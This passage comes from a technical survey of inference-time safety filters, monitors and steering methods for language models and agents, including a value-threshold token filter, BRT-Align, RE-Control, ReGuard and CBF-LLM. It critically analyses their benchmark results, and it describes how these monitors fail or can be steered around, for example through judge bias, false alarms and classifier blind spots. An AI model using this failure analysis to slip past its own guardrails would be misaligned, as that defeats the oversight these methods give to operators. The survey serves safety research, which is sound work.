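Einbinder and colleagues trained a small network to estimate V from the base model's hidden states, using 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 answers to each. Llama-3.1-8B labelled the answers as safe or unsafe. At each step, the filter drew one token from the base model and kept it if its estimated value passed. Otherwise it drew up to 39 more and took the first that passed. If all 40 failed, it used the token with the highest estimated value.

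On HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations for training and testing assistants, the base model's answers were harmless 84% of the time without a filter. With the filter, the results were as follows:

| Limit on needless interventions (α) | Harmless | Helpful | Identical to the base model's answer | Answers that needed the fallback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 0.5% |
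| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 1.5% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 4.5% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 9.5% |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 68.0% |

At α = 45%, the filter prevented more than half of the harmful answers and left 44% of all answers unchanged. The drop in the helpfulness score overstates the real loss, because the judge counted an answer as helpful if it did what the user asked, even when the request was criminal. Replacing burglary tips with a refusal therefore lowers the score.

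At α = 5%, the filter didn't measurably reduce harm, although it changed 17% of the answers. If it changed about 5% of the safe answers, as intended, then it must also have changed most of the unsafe ones. The new versions were evidently about as harmful as the old ones. On BeaverTails, another collection of prompts, the same setting left 85% of answers identical, and 86.5% of answers were harmless, compared with 86% without the filter. With a low threshold, the filter may thus detect that an answer is going wrong but accept the next token that looks slightly better.

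The researchers also used their estimator in three other methods, including the Gibbs tilt. For a given level of safety, the filter's answers stayed closer to the base model's than those of the other methods did. Its trade-off between safety and helpfulness was similar or somewhat better on two datasets and no better on the third, PKU-SafeRLHF.

Llama-3.1-8B both labelled the training data and judged the results, so the filter was trained on labels from the same model that later graded it. The researchers agreed with 91.4% of its safety labels on 280 examples. That is reasonable agreement, but they had repeatedly revised the judge's instructions to bring its labels closer to human ones, and some of the measured improvement could still come from the judge's biases. This affects the comparison between methods less because they all used the same estimator.

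### When the estimate is wrong

One clear advantage of a hard threshold is that errors in the estimated values matter only if they move a token across the threshold c. Suppose each estimate may be wrong by up to 0.1. These errors can shift up to 10% of the probability between tokens for a tilt with λ = 2, and up to 46% with λ = 10. They shift none for a threshold if every true value is more than 0.1 away from c. But if tokens just above c hold half of the probability that should pass, the errors can remove that half.

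To test this, Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to the estimated values. The filter's answers were harmless more often than the tilt's in 14 of 15 comparisons. They take this as evidence that the filter is more robust, but the filter was already ahead without noise. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the strongest noise reduced the filter's share of harmless answers from 93.5% to 87.5%, while the tilt's stayed at 79.5%. The tilt used λ = 0.2, which can change the relative probability of two tokens by a factor of at most 1.22, so noise in the values could hardly affect it. The experiment shows that the filter still works with noisy values, but it doesn't show that noise harms the filter less than it harms the tilt.

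Estimator errors do more damage when most of the available tokens are bad. Suppose 99% of the base model's probability is on tokens that lead to harm, and the estimator correctly passes the other 1% but also mistakenly passes 5% of the harmful share. Harmful tokens then make up about 83% of the probability that passes the filter. So an estimator that is right 95% of the time on average can still let through mostly harmful tokens in the situations the filter is meant for. The filter does check again at the next token, which helps if the text can still recover.

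Given one safe and one unsafe answer, the estimator in these experiments scored the safe one higher 94% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset and the part of the answer. But its probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 13 to 20 percentage points on average, which is one reason to set the threshold from data instead of treating c as a literal probability.

Some of the inaccuracy may come from the training method. Unsafe answers were rare, so the researchers gave errors on them a weight of 0.7 and errors on safe ones 0.3. With an ordinary classification loss, these weights alone would make 0.79 the best estimate for a prefix with a true value of 0.9. The researchers also penalised sudden changes in the estimate between neighbouring tokens to make it steadier. But a true value function sometimes has to change suddenly, as in the token tree, where it goes from 0.3 to 0 or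 1 in a single token.

The estimator was also hardly better at the end of an answer than at the beginning, though an exact V becomes more certain as the text unfolds and reaches zero or one when it ends. On HH-RLHF, its average score over the first quarter of the text identified 70% of the unsafe answers, and its average over the last quarter identified 69%. It may have relied heavily on the prompt, as the early HaloGuard monitor did, and made little use of the answer itself.

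In some published examples, the filter made answers worse. When asked about Molotov cocktails, the base model declined and suggested reading about their history instead. With the filter at α = 25%, the answer was the same until the middle of the second sentence, where the filter replaced a token. The answer then added a disclaimer about educational purposes and began to describe how the device is made. A filter that used exact values could never turn a safe answer into an unsafe one.

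### Values for the wrong model or the wrong prompts

A network trained on outcome labels learns the value for whatever process wrote the training texts. Changing how the model selects tokens is enough to change V. If the base model in the token tree used greedy decoding, it would always choose A, and the value at the start would be zero instead of 0.3.

V describes what the base model would do without the filter, but the filter will keep intervening. The filtered model does at least as well as V predicts, so exact values of V are conservative, like the estimates that Cao and colleagues used to limit toxic tokens.

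In *Collab*, Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) write the same tilt with a different value, which avoids the excess caution by assuming that the best possible controller chooses all later tokens. But they note that this optimal value is unavailable in practice, so any method based on it must approximate it. The base model's value is easier to estimate, by generating continuations from the model and counting how many are safe.

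Estimation errors from unfamiliar text, by contrast, can make a filter either too strict or too lenient. When a filter rejects the base model's usual tokens, it moves the text towards prefixes that were rare in the training data, so its next estimates may be less reliable. New kinds of prompt cause the same problem. BarrierSteer did worse against the adaptive attack, which was not used in its training. This is expected when values are learned on other prompts, but an attack that searches for weaknesses would also be harder for any defence.

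### When the candidate list is too short

The averaging property implies that a good token exists somewhere in the vocabulary, but that token may not be among the candidates a program examines. FUDGE considers only the 200 most probable tokens. Yang and Klein give this as one of two reasons why FUDGE can't guarantee that the text will have the desired attribute. The other is that the predictor makes errors.

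How much this matters depends on how far the current value is above the threshold. Let q be the combined probability of the tokens that pass. Their values are at most one and those of the others are below c, so V(x) ≤ q + (1 − q)c, which gives

q ≥ (V(x) − c)/(1 − c).

With c = 0.5 and a current value of 0.9, tokens with at least 80% of the total probability pass the filter, so 40 draws will almost always include a good one. With a current value of 0.51, the bound guarantees only 2%, and all 40 draws could miss the good tokens 45% of the time. A short list is therefore a problem mainly when the text is close to the threshold, which is when the filter is needed most.

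In Einbinder and colleagues' experiments, short candidate lists don't seem to have been the main cause of failed searches. At α = 85% on HH-RLHF, about 70% of answers needed the fallback with 10 candidates, and about 72% needed it with 80. If good tokens had been present but rare, drawing eight times as many candidates should have found more of them. Either the prompts started below the very high threshold, or the estimator gave low values to nearly every continuation. The second can't happen with an exact value function when the prefix is above the threshold.

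## Forecasting harm from hidden states

A controller can use a value function to alter a hidden state as well as to choose between tokens. Karnik and Bansal's method, BRT-Align, does this with a value function from reachability analysis, a branch of control theory that works backwards from failures to the states that lead to them.

### Backward reachable tubes

The backward reachable tube is the set of all states from which a system will fail within a given horizon, whatever the controller does. The car in the earlier example, travelling at 20 m/s and 30 m from the wall, will hit it after two seconds even under full braking. This state is therefore in the tube for a two-second horizon but not for a one-second horizon. For a horizon of four seconds or more, the tube contains every distance below 40 m at this speed.

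If a state is in the backward reachable tube but hasn't failed yet, failure is unavoidable within the horizon. A backward reachable set is narrower, because it contains only the states from which the system will be in a failure state at the end of the horizon. For example, a text with an insult in the middle and a polite ending can start inside the tube but outside the set.

To compute the tube, engineers use the worst-case value function introduced earlier, but with a limited horizon that ends at time T:

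V(z_t) = max over controllers of min_{t ≤ τ ≤ T} ℓ(z_τ).

Failed states have a score ℓ of zero or less, so the tube is the set of states with V ≤ 0.

### How BRT-Align learns the value

Karnik and Bansal define failure using a version of RoBERTa, trained on about 58 million tweets, that estimates the probability c that a text is offensive. The score is ℓ = 0.5 − c, so a text with c = 0.7 scores −0.2. They had five models continue prompts from BeaverTails and, at each token, saved the hidden state at layer 20 and the score of the text so far. They then trained a small network to predict the value from the hidden state alone.

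Its training targets come from a recursion that runs backwards from the last token:

V(z_T) = ℓ(z_T)

V(z_t) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z_t) + γ min{ ℓ(z_t), V(z_{t+1}) }.

Here γ is a discount factor, unrelated to the γ in the barrier rule. With γ = 1, the value is the lower of the current score and the next value. If a text scores 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 at four successive tokens, the values are −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 and 0.1. The negative third score lowers the first two values but doesn't affect the last, because each value depends only on current and later scores.

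Karnik and Bansal set γ to 0.99, which mixes a little of the present score into the value at each step. Over many steps, this shortens the horizon. Suppose a text scores a steady 0.4 until one token takes it to −0.2. The value k tokens before the failure is

0.4 (1 − 0.99^k) − 0.2 × 0.99^k,

which is negative for the last 40 tokens before the failure and positive before that. Even a perfectly trained network would therefore raise no alarm 100 tokens ahead. The horizon is longer if the failure is more severe or the earlier scores are closer to zero.

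A simpler version of BRT-Align gives every token the final score of the text as its target. In the four-token example, all the targets are 0.1, and the text counts as safe. Training for the recursive version starts from this simpler version's trained network and gradually gives more weight to the tokens before the last.

### What "inevitable" means

Formally, a state is in the tube only if no control can prevent the failure. But BRT-Align's network learns from texts that the models wrote without intervention, so V ≤ 0 means only that the text will become offensive if nobody intervenes. Karnik and Bansal call harm from such states inevitable, although their steering method usually prevents it. The equivalent for a car would be a tube calculated without a driver, which would include many states from which braking could still prevent a crash.

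This is a reasonable basis for a monitor, which has to raise the alarm while recovery is still possible. But a negative value does not show whether a correction can succeed.

The method assumes greedy decoding, so its "worst case" is the worst moment in a single text, not the worst of all the texts the model might write. With sampling, the same hidden state may lead to a polite answer in one run and an insult in the next.

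Under greedy decoding, the lowest future score can't fall as the text advances, because each step only removes a score from the set whose minimum is taken. If the values were exact and undiscounted, every text that becomes offensive would have a negative value from the prompt onwards, so the alarm would come before the first token. A later alarm must result from the discount, an error in the network or information missing from the single hidden state.

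### Gradient ascent on an expected reward

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, had already trained a value function on hidden states. Their method, RE-Control, predicts an average instead of a minimum. A reward model scores the finished text, and the value at every earlier token is the expected value at the next one:

V(s_t) = E[ V(s_{t+1}) ].

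This is the averaging property again, with expected reward in place of the probability of a safe ending. The network learns from several sampled answers to each prompt. Its training targets are like those of CD-Q, except that they use the next token in the sampled answer instead of an average over all possible next tokens.

A reward for the finished text can miss a low score partway through, as in the earlier comparison of worst-case and final scores. Averaging can also hide a bad ending. Suppose that text generated from a hidden state keeps a steady score of 0.4 in 70% of runs and ends at −0.4 in the other 30%. The expected final score is 0.16, so a monitor that raises an alarm when this value is zero or below would miss the 30% risk of a bad ending.

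RE-Control corrects the hidden state by gradient ascent. It starts with a correction of u = 0 and repeats

u ← u + α∇V(s + u)

a fixed number of times. Kong and colleagues keep the correction small by limiting the step size α and the number of updates. There is no threshold below which the method starts to act, so it adjusts the state at every token, even when the text is fine.

They make this adjustment at the last layer, where its effect is easy to describe. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* gives the full step, in which the model multiplies the corrected vector by a matrix to get the token scores.

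Adding u therefore raises the score of each token by w·u, where w is that token's row of the matrix, and multiplies its probability by exp(w·u) before rescaling. This resembles the Gibbs tilt, but RE-Control never computes the value of the text with each candidate token appended. It makes the hidden state more like those that preceded good answers, which doesn't guarantee that the next token will lead to one. The method also needs a lot of training data. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) gives a figure of 349,000 prompts for one dataset.

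In Kong and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 compared each method's answers with the preferred answers in the datasets. RE-Control's win rate was between 10.2% and 24.6% higher than that of a method that added a fixed vector throughout, which suggests that recomputing the correction at each token helps. GPT-4 also judged helpfulness, accuracy and insight, so the win rate doesn't measure safety alone. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) uses the same kind of correction but also trains the value function on the hidden states of preferred and rejected answers.

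### How early BRT-Align raises the alarm

Karnik and Bansal recorded the first token at which each version of BRT-Align correctly predicted an offensive text:

| Model | Recursive version | Final-label version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.8 | 13.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 10.2 | 13.4 |
| Ministral-8B | 11.8 | 14.4 |
| Falcon-7B | 7.4 | 10.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.3 | 28.9 |

The paper reports that the recursive version anticipates harmful texts by 7 to 10 tokens on average, but it gives no figures for when the offensive words appeared, so the lead is hard to check. The recursive version also raises more alarms in general. On Llama-2-7B, it wrongly flagged 25% of safe texts, compared with 16% for the final-label version. A monitor can always detect harm earlier if it flags all texts more readily.

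The recursive version correctly flagged 98.5% of the offensive texts from Llama-2-7B, but it also wrongly flagged 25% of the inoffensive ones. On BeaverTails, only 14.1% of Llama-2-7B's answers were offensive, so false alarms would outnumber correct ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the monitor would correctly flag 139 of the 141 offensive ones and wrongly flag about 215 of the other 859, so only 39% of its alarms would be correct.

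This calculation assumes that the detection rates apply to BeaverTails, because the paper doesn't name the dataset behind them. The share of correct alarms would be lower on the other two datasets, where offensive answers were rarer:

| Dataset | Offensive answers | Correct alarms, recursive version | Correct alarms, final-label version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BeaverTails | 14.1% | 39% | 50% |
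| RealToxicityPrompts | 11.5% | 34% | 44% |
| UltraSafety | 4.1% | 14% | 20% |

The researchers' own monitoring tests on RealToxicityPrompts and UltraSafety, a set of 3,000 jailbreak prompts, used equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases. With that balance and the same detection rates, 80% of the recursive version's alarms would be correct. An operator who stopped the model at every alarm would see results much closer to the figures in the table.

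The other methods did far worse as monitors. SaP, which uses a learned polytope, flagged almost every text from Llama-2-7B, and RE-Control flagged almost none. Karnik and Bansal had set RE-Control's reward to their own offensiveness score, so under greedy decoding its target was the final score of the text, as in the final-label version of BRT-Align. Yet the final-label version caught 96% of the offensive texts.

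The difference must therefore come from training, not from the choice between a minimum and an average. RE-Control has to pass the final score back through the text one token at a time, using its own estimates. The recursive version of BRT-Align has the same difficulty, but it starts from a network that has already learned the final labels. With better training, RE-Control might have been a much better monitor.

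### Steering away from offensive text

BRT-Align leaves the hidden state alone while its value is above a threshold α. Otherwise, it samples vectors from a ball of radius R around zero and adds the one that gives the highest value:

u = 0 if V(z) > α

u = the sampled vector with the highest V(z + u) if V(z) ≤ α.

Karnik and Bansal tested this on prompts that had led to offensive text without steering. The table shows how often the new text was inoffensive, along with a coherence score that measures how similar in meaning the text is to the prompt:

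| Model | SaP | RE-Control | BRT-Align, final-label | BRT-Align, recursive | Coherence, RE-Control | Coherence, BRT-Align (recursive) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 11.7% | 33.4% | 84.7% | 84.8% | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Llama-2-7B | 19.0% | 48.4% | 70.6% | 73.1% | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Ministral-8B | 21.6% | 38.0% | 66.5% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Falcon-7B | 29.9% | 16.9% | 28.6% | 54.0% | 0.60 | 0.56 |
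| gpt-oss-20b | 40.3% | 40.4% | 61.0% | 67.4% | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The recursive version did best on all five models, but the final-label version came within seven percentage points of it on every model except Falcon. So most of the advantage over SaP and RE-Control doesn't depend on modelling the lowest score along the path.

Coherence fell on every model. Some of the drop may be harmless, since a text that moves away from an offensive prompt will be less similar to it. But some of the steered text makes little sense. For example, the steered Llama model continued a prompt beginning "Regardless of your current feelings, how would" with a question about how "you" would feel in the shoes of "a 5000mm snowstorm".

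The size of the corrections could be one reason. The paper describes them as minimal, but the rule picks the vector with the highest value, not the shortest one that works. For Qwen, the chosen radius was 100, while the longest hidden state at that layer had a length of 80. For Falcon, the radius was 120 and the longest state 117.5. A correction can therefore be larger than the state it adjusts.

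Random sampling makes this worse. In a space with more than a thousand dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so nearly all uniformly drawn samples have close to the maximum length. A random direction is also nearly perpendicular to the direction in which the value rises fastest, so most of the added vector is probably noise. Gradient ascent avoids this problem but relies on an accurate gradient from the network.

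A further test with one training run covered all prompts, including those that had led to inoffensive text. Steering with the recursive version reduced Qwen's share of offensive answers from 8.0% to 3.2%. Correcting 85% of the offensive answers without making any others offensive would have reduced the share to about 1.2%. Differences in how the results average over the three datasets might explain part of the gap, but given how many false alarms the monitor raises, steering probably also made some inoffensive answers offensive.

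### One classifier for three jobs

The same RoBERTa classifier defines offensiveness, supplies the training targets and measures the final safety rate. If it misses some kinds of offensive text, the value network can learn to steer generation toward them, which will raise the measured safety rate. An independent judge could have tested for this. The researchers also chose the threshold and radius on the BeaverTails test set, one of the three datasets in the results, although they tuned RE-Control there too.

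Offensiveness is also a poor measure of harm. UltraSafety consists of harmful instructions, yet every model gave offensive answers less often on it than on the other two datasets. For gpt-oss-20b, the rate was 0.4%. Some of these answers may have been refusals, but polite instructions for making a weapon would also count as safe. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that their experiments cover only offensive language. They say the method could use a different classifier, but they did not test whether a hidden state would predict other harms.

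### When the harm lies in an action

Even a good text classifier may miss the harm when a model acts as an agent that steers a car or spends money. The phrase "steer left" is harmless as text, but acting on it can cause a crash. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines failure by what happens in the world. In its driving simulation, the score ℓ is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For a shopping agent, ℓ is the budget minus the total cost of the cart.

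Their guardrail, ReGuard, estimates a value for each possible action:

Q(z, a) = min{ ℓ(s₊), E[ V(z₊) ] }, where V(z) = max_a Q(z, a).

Here z is the agent's history of observations and actions, s₊ is the state of the world after action a, and z₊ is the updated history. In a deterministic world, Q is the lowest score that will follow if the agent takes action a and then always chooses the best action available. In that case, a negative Q means that failure is unavoidable after action a, whereas BRT-Align's value only describes what happens without intervention.

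ReGuard uses Q to monitor actions and to choose replacements. It lets an action through if its Q is positive. Otherwise, a fallback policy replaces it with the action that has the highest Q. If the Q values are exact, this gives the guardrail recursive feasibility. Many existing guardrails can only refuse, and a car heading for an obstacle may crash if its controller refuses to steer.

Pandya and colleagues built ReGuard by training a one-billion-parameter Llama model so that its token scores serve as Q-values. An action can consist of several tokens, but the world changes only when the action is complete, so they discounted the value once per action rather than once per token. They also restricted training to tokens to which the original model assigns high probability, because a model trained only for safety could otherwise produce gibberish.

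### Steering a simulated car

In the driving simulation, the agent reads a text description of the car's surroundings and chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. The car moves at a constant speed past two round obstacles, so stopping isn't an option. The table shows how often the car reached its goal or failed when each controller chose every action:

| Controller | Reached the goal | Failed |
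| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference controller with direct access to the car's true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Policy trained on the reference controller's actions | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on a language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came close to the reference controller while working only from text. GPT-5 and GPT-4o had no training for the task, and GPT-5 could do little reasoning, so their results are weak evidence about what newer models could do. The policy trained on a language model's judgements did badly because those judgements were unreliable. Pandya and colleagues modelled this kind of policy on methods such as BRT-Align and RE-Control, but didn't test those methods.

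ReGuard's monitor is less reliable than its driving. The monitor approved 99% of the actions after which the fallback policy could keep the car safe, but also 44% of those after which the fallback policy failed. Pandya and colleagues explain that the monitor overestimates the fallback policy's ability to recover.

A second experiment tested how much the timing of an intervention matters. Three Llama models of different sizes controlled the car, and a guardrail intervened only when its monitor raised an alarm. One monitor, based on the existing guardrail LlamaGuard, had learned to predict whether the next action would cause a failure. When the guardrail using this monitor responded to alarms by stopping the simulation, it had the lowest failure rate, but the car reached its goal no more often than without a guardrail.

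The policy trained on the reference controller's actions had reached the goal 81.9% of the time when it drove throughout. When it was used as the fallback for this one-step monitor, it barely improved the success rate, because the monitor often switched to it when a crash was already unavoidable. This is direct evidence, though only from a toy simulation, that a one-step check can come too late even when a good correction is available. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models.

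### Shopping carts and spoken advice

The shopping experiment includes a dead end that is easy to check by hand. The agent has a budget of $50 and can remove at most five items before checkout. In one example from Pandya and colleagues, the cart holds seven items costing $209.99, $101.99, $68.50, $34.00, $23.95, $16.99 and $14.47. A Llama model without a guardrail first removed the items at $68.50 and $23.95. It could still have finished within budget by removing those at $209.99, $101.99 and $34.00.

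Instead, it removed the $14.47 item. With two removals left, the lowest total it could reach was $34.00 + $16.99 = $50.99, which was 99 cents too high, so failure was unavoidable. Every removal had lowered the total, so a check on the total alone would have shown steady progress. The model finished at $118.98, while ReGuard removed a different set of items and finished at $40.94.

ReGuard and GPT-4o each stayed within budget for seven of eight carts, compared with four or five for the smaller Llama models. Eight carts are too few to separate these results with much confidence. The test also departs from the formal definition of value, because it counted only the total at checkout rather than scoring the whole path. This cart started $419.89 over budget, so its lowest score was negative whatever the agent did.

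In the last simulation, ReGuard gave driving advice in full sentences to another Llama model playing a human driver. To keep the advice readable, the method combined ReGuard's Q-values with the original model's token scores, which is another form of the Gibbs tilt. When ReGuard stepped in only if the driver's intended action looked dangerous, the success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. For a driver who listened only to urgent advice, it rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. ReGuard was given the correct steering action, so this experiment tested whether it could persuade the driver, not whether it could work out what to do.

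All three experiments depend on a simulator that reliably detects when an action has led to harm, a limitation Pandya and colleagues acknowledge. A simulator can calculate a collision or a cart total exactly, but to judge a chatbot's written instructions, it would also have to predict what readers will do with them.

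## Trying out continuations before committing

A controller can generate possible continuations and score them before deciding what to write, instead of relying on a learned prediction of how the text will end. Control engineers have a standard procedure for this, called predictive control, and the methods for language models differ mainly in how much of it they use.

### Planning ahead and carrying out the first step

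At each step, a predictive controller looks for the sequence of H inputs with the best predicted result:

minimise C(x_0, …, x_H, u_0, …, u_{H−1})

subject to x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k) and h(x_k) ≥ 0 for every k.

The cost C might combine the distance from a goal with the effort of getting there. The controller carries out u_0, drops the rest of the plan, observes the new state and solves the problem again with the horizon moved one step forward. This lets it correct for disturbances and react to whatever has just come within its horizon.

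A program can often find the exact best plan for a simple machine. Text has too many possible sequences for this, so language methods sample a few plans and pick the best one. *LLMPC* (Maher, 2025) measured how far this approach falls short of the optimum on a problem with a known solution, moving a weight on a spring to a target position. GPT-4o-mini suggested sequences of forces, and a program chose the one with the lowest cost. The cost averaged 8.21 times the optimum with one suggestion, 2.89 times with five, and 1.30 times with 15. We can't infer much about text from the exact ratios, but they show that a plan chosen from only a few samples can be much worse than the best one.

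Maher also had GPT-4o revise travel itineraries after a program listed the constraints they broke. The success rate was 14.5% with a single attempt and 44.6% with seven rounds. GPT-4o could undo any mistake between rounds because nobody had started travelling, but a controller can't take back tokens it has already shown to a user.

### Why a plan has to end somewhere safe

Planning ahead doesn't prevent dead ends by itself. The car in the earlier example travels at 20 m/s and needs 40 m to stop. If its controller plans one second ahead and only requires that the car doesn't hit the wall within that second, it does nothing until the wall is 20 m away. Even at 18 m it finds a valid plan, because full braking covers only 17.5 m in the first second, but a crash became unavoidable once the car was less than 40 m from the wall.

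The usual remedy is to require every plan to end in a terminal set, which is a set of states where a known backup controller can keep the system indefinitely. For the car, this could be all states in which the distance to the wall is at least the stopping distance, with a backup controller that brakes. A one-second plan is then valid only if the car can still stop before the wall after the plan ends.

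This requirement gives recursive feasibility. Suppose the controller has a valid plan u_0, …, u_{H−1} that ends in the terminal set. After carrying out u_0, it still has u_1, …, u_{H−1}, and it has already checked every state they lead to. The backup controller supplies the last input, which keeps the state in the terminal set. So there is a valid plan at the next step and, by the same argument, at every later step. Without a terminal set, there may be no valid input to complete the plan.

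The proof assumes that the predictions are correct, but a gust of wind could make them wrong. Text avoids this problem because appending a chosen token always produces the predicted prefix. A natural terminal set is the set of finished texts with an acceptable score. Once a controller has generated a continuation that ends in this set, it can store that continuation and follow it to the end if all later searches fail. A stock refusal could serve the same purpose if appending it to any prefix gives an acceptable score. As with the barrier rule, this guarantees an acceptable score, but the text could still be harmful.

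### Predictive safety filters and barrier rules within a plan

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) turn this idea into a filter in *A Predictive Safety Filter for Learning-Based Control of Constrained Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*. Another controller, which may be unsafe, proposes an input u_p. The filter then solves

minimise ‖u_0 − u_p‖²

over all valid plans that start with u_0 and end in the terminal set. Like a barrier filter, it makes the smallest change to the proposed input, but it judges the input by whether a safe plan can follow. If a new search fails, the filter continues with the last valid plan and then hands over to the backup controller.

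The terminal set can be small and simple, because planning extends it. Suppose it contains only states in which the car is standing still in front of the wall. With a horizon of four seconds, the filter can find a plan that stops the car from 20 m/s. With a horizon of two seconds, no plan can stop it from more than 10 m/s, so the filter will never let a car that starts slowly go faster than that. A short horizon therefore makes this filter too cautious, whereas it makes a controller without a terminal set unsafe.

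In *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function*, Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath (2021) combine the two ideas differently, by requiring the barrier rule at every step of the plan instead of only h(x_k) ≥ 0. This makes the controller react before an obstacle comes within its horizon. If the car's controller plans one second ahead in ten steps, with the distance as h and γ = 0.9, it first has to brake 38 m from the wall. A one-step barrier with the same γ acts at 20 m, as does a one-second plan without the barrier rule. But 38 m is still slightly too late, so the combination also needs a long enough horizon or a terminal set.

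### Blocks of three tokens in CBF-LLM

Miyaoka and Inoue designed a multi-step version of CBF-LLM to make the filter less cautious, not to avoid dead ends. The program samples blocks of H tokens from the base model and keeps a block y if h(x followed by y) ≥ γ h(x). Once it has K such blocks, it picks one at random, weighted by its probability under the base model, and appends the whole block.

The rule applies only at the end of a block, so the score may be negative in between. This should let through sentences such as "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!", but the experiment used blocks of just three tokens. Any three consecutive tokens include the end of a block, so the filter rejects text whose score stays negative for three tokens in a row. The compliment in the example comes well over three tokens after "clumsy", so the filter would probably still reject the sentence.

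Unlike predictive control, the method has no terminal set and doesn't replan within a block. In the earlier token tree, blocks of three tokens are just long enough for the method to reject A. If the dead end came one token later, the method could append a block beginning with A and get stuck. The published procedure would then sample forever, because it stops only after finding K admissible blocks.

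Miyaoka and Inoue compared this version with blockwise best-of-K, which samples K blocks and keeps the one with the highest score. They used the same 50 openings as before and set γ to 0.2:

| K | Non-positive texts, CBF-LLM | Non-positive texts, best-of-K | Naturalness, CBF-LLM | Naturalness, best-of-K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0% | 30% | 0.722 | 0.592 |
| 4 | 0% | 2% | 0.718 | 0.695 |
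| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0.727 | 0.701 |

CBF-LLM did much better than Best-of-K at K = 2, but K means different things for the two methods. Best-of-2 examines exactly two blocks, while CBF-LLM examines as many as it needs to find two that pass. The algorithm also enforces CBF-LLM's rate of zero, if the sentiment classifier was the judge here too. At K = 5, the two methods differ only slightly, in naturalness.

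Some of that difference may not come from the barrier rule. The program samples blocks from the base model, so probable blocks turn up more often, and it favours them again when it picks one. With many candidates, a block that is twice as probable as another is four times as likely to be chosen. This makes the text more predictable, as a lower temperature would. The naturalness scores also don't seem comparable with those of the single-token experiment, in which even unfiltered text scored only 0.375.

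### Choosing the best block by its predicted ending

Mudgal and colleagues introduced blockwise best-of-K as part of their controlled decoding method, and their version looks further ahead than the one in this comparison. They score each block with the prefix scorer described earlier, so the score reflects what is likely to follow the block. This value function partly serves the purpose of a terminal set, but it offers no guarantee, because the method always takes the best of the K blocks, even if all of them lead to harm.

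The method lies between token-by-token control and ordinary best-of-K, which writes K complete answers and keeps the best. Mudgal and colleagues matched the reward of ordinary best-of-K with a K up to ten times smaller. A simple calculation shows why. Choosing the best of four candidates at each of four blocks requires about as much text as writing four complete answers, but if the quality of one block doesn't depend on the others, only one complete answer in 4⁴ = 256 would have all four blocks in the top quarter.

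More frequent choices also take the text further from the base model. The researchers limit the KL divergence from above by

(log K − (K − 1)/K) × number of blocks.

For K = 4, the limit on divergence is 0.64 per block. For a 128-token answer, the total limit is about 2.5 with 32-token blocks and about 27 with three-token blocks. Mudgal and colleagues compared methods only at divergences below ten, because above that a model shows clear signs of overfitting to the reward.

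### Keeping only the first step of a rollout

*Non-Myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduces Predictive-Decoding for reasoning tasks. This method is closer to predictive control because it replans after every step. A step is a line of reasoning or code, or an agent's action, rather than a token.

The researchers first looked for evidence that language models are short-sighted. They compared Llama-3-8B's greedy solutions to mathematics problems with the most probable complete solutions they could find by searching. On GSM8K, the search found a clearly more probable solution for 63% of problems, including 77% of those the model got wrong and 57% of those it got right. So choosing the most probable token each time often misses the most probable text, although a more probable solution isn't necessarily correct.

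They also found that the first wrong step in a solution scored about the same as correct steps, and the error didn't stand out until a few steps later. Safety scores have a similar problem when they detect harm too late. But looking ahead made the scores only somewhat more reliable. When GPT-3.5 judged an agent's progress in a simulated household, showing it three more steps raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.13 to 0.29. On GSM8K, the calibration error of Llama-3-8B's scores fell slightly, from 0.332 to 0.323, but their correlation with human labels also fell, from 0.42 to 0.38.

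Predictive-Decoding samples K rollouts, each several steps long, and gives each rollout a weight of exp(J/τ). J is the rollout's score, and τ sets how strongly the method favours high scores. It then draws one rollout at random in proportion to the weights, keeps its first step and plans again. The stated aim is to choose the first step a with probability

p(a) ∝ P(a) exp( E[J | a] / τ ).

This is the Gibbs tilt again, with the average score of the rollouts in place of a learned value.

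But the sampling procedure doesn't quite produce this formula. It weights each rollout separately, so it averages exp(J/τ) instead of J, which favours steps with uncertain results. Suppose two first steps are equally probable and τ = 0.2. If one always leads to a score of 0.6 and the other leads to 1 or 0 with equal chances, the formula makes the steady step 1.6 times as likely as the uncertain one, while the sampling procedure makes the uncertain step 3.7 times as likely as the steady one. Favouring the uncertain step makes sense if the controller can steer towards the good ending later. If it can't, half of the texts that begin with that step will score 0.

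In the main experiments, J was the probability that the base model gave to the rollout. The results were good on several tasks:

| Task and model | Ordinary generation | Predictive-Decoding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (mathematics), Llama-3-8B | 71.3% | 78.5% |
| MATH (harder mathematics), Llama-3-8B | 29.7% | 34.0% |
| HumanEval (coding), Llama-3-8B | 44.3% | 57.3% |
| AlfWorld (simulated household), Llama-3.1-70B | 19.4% | 44.0% |

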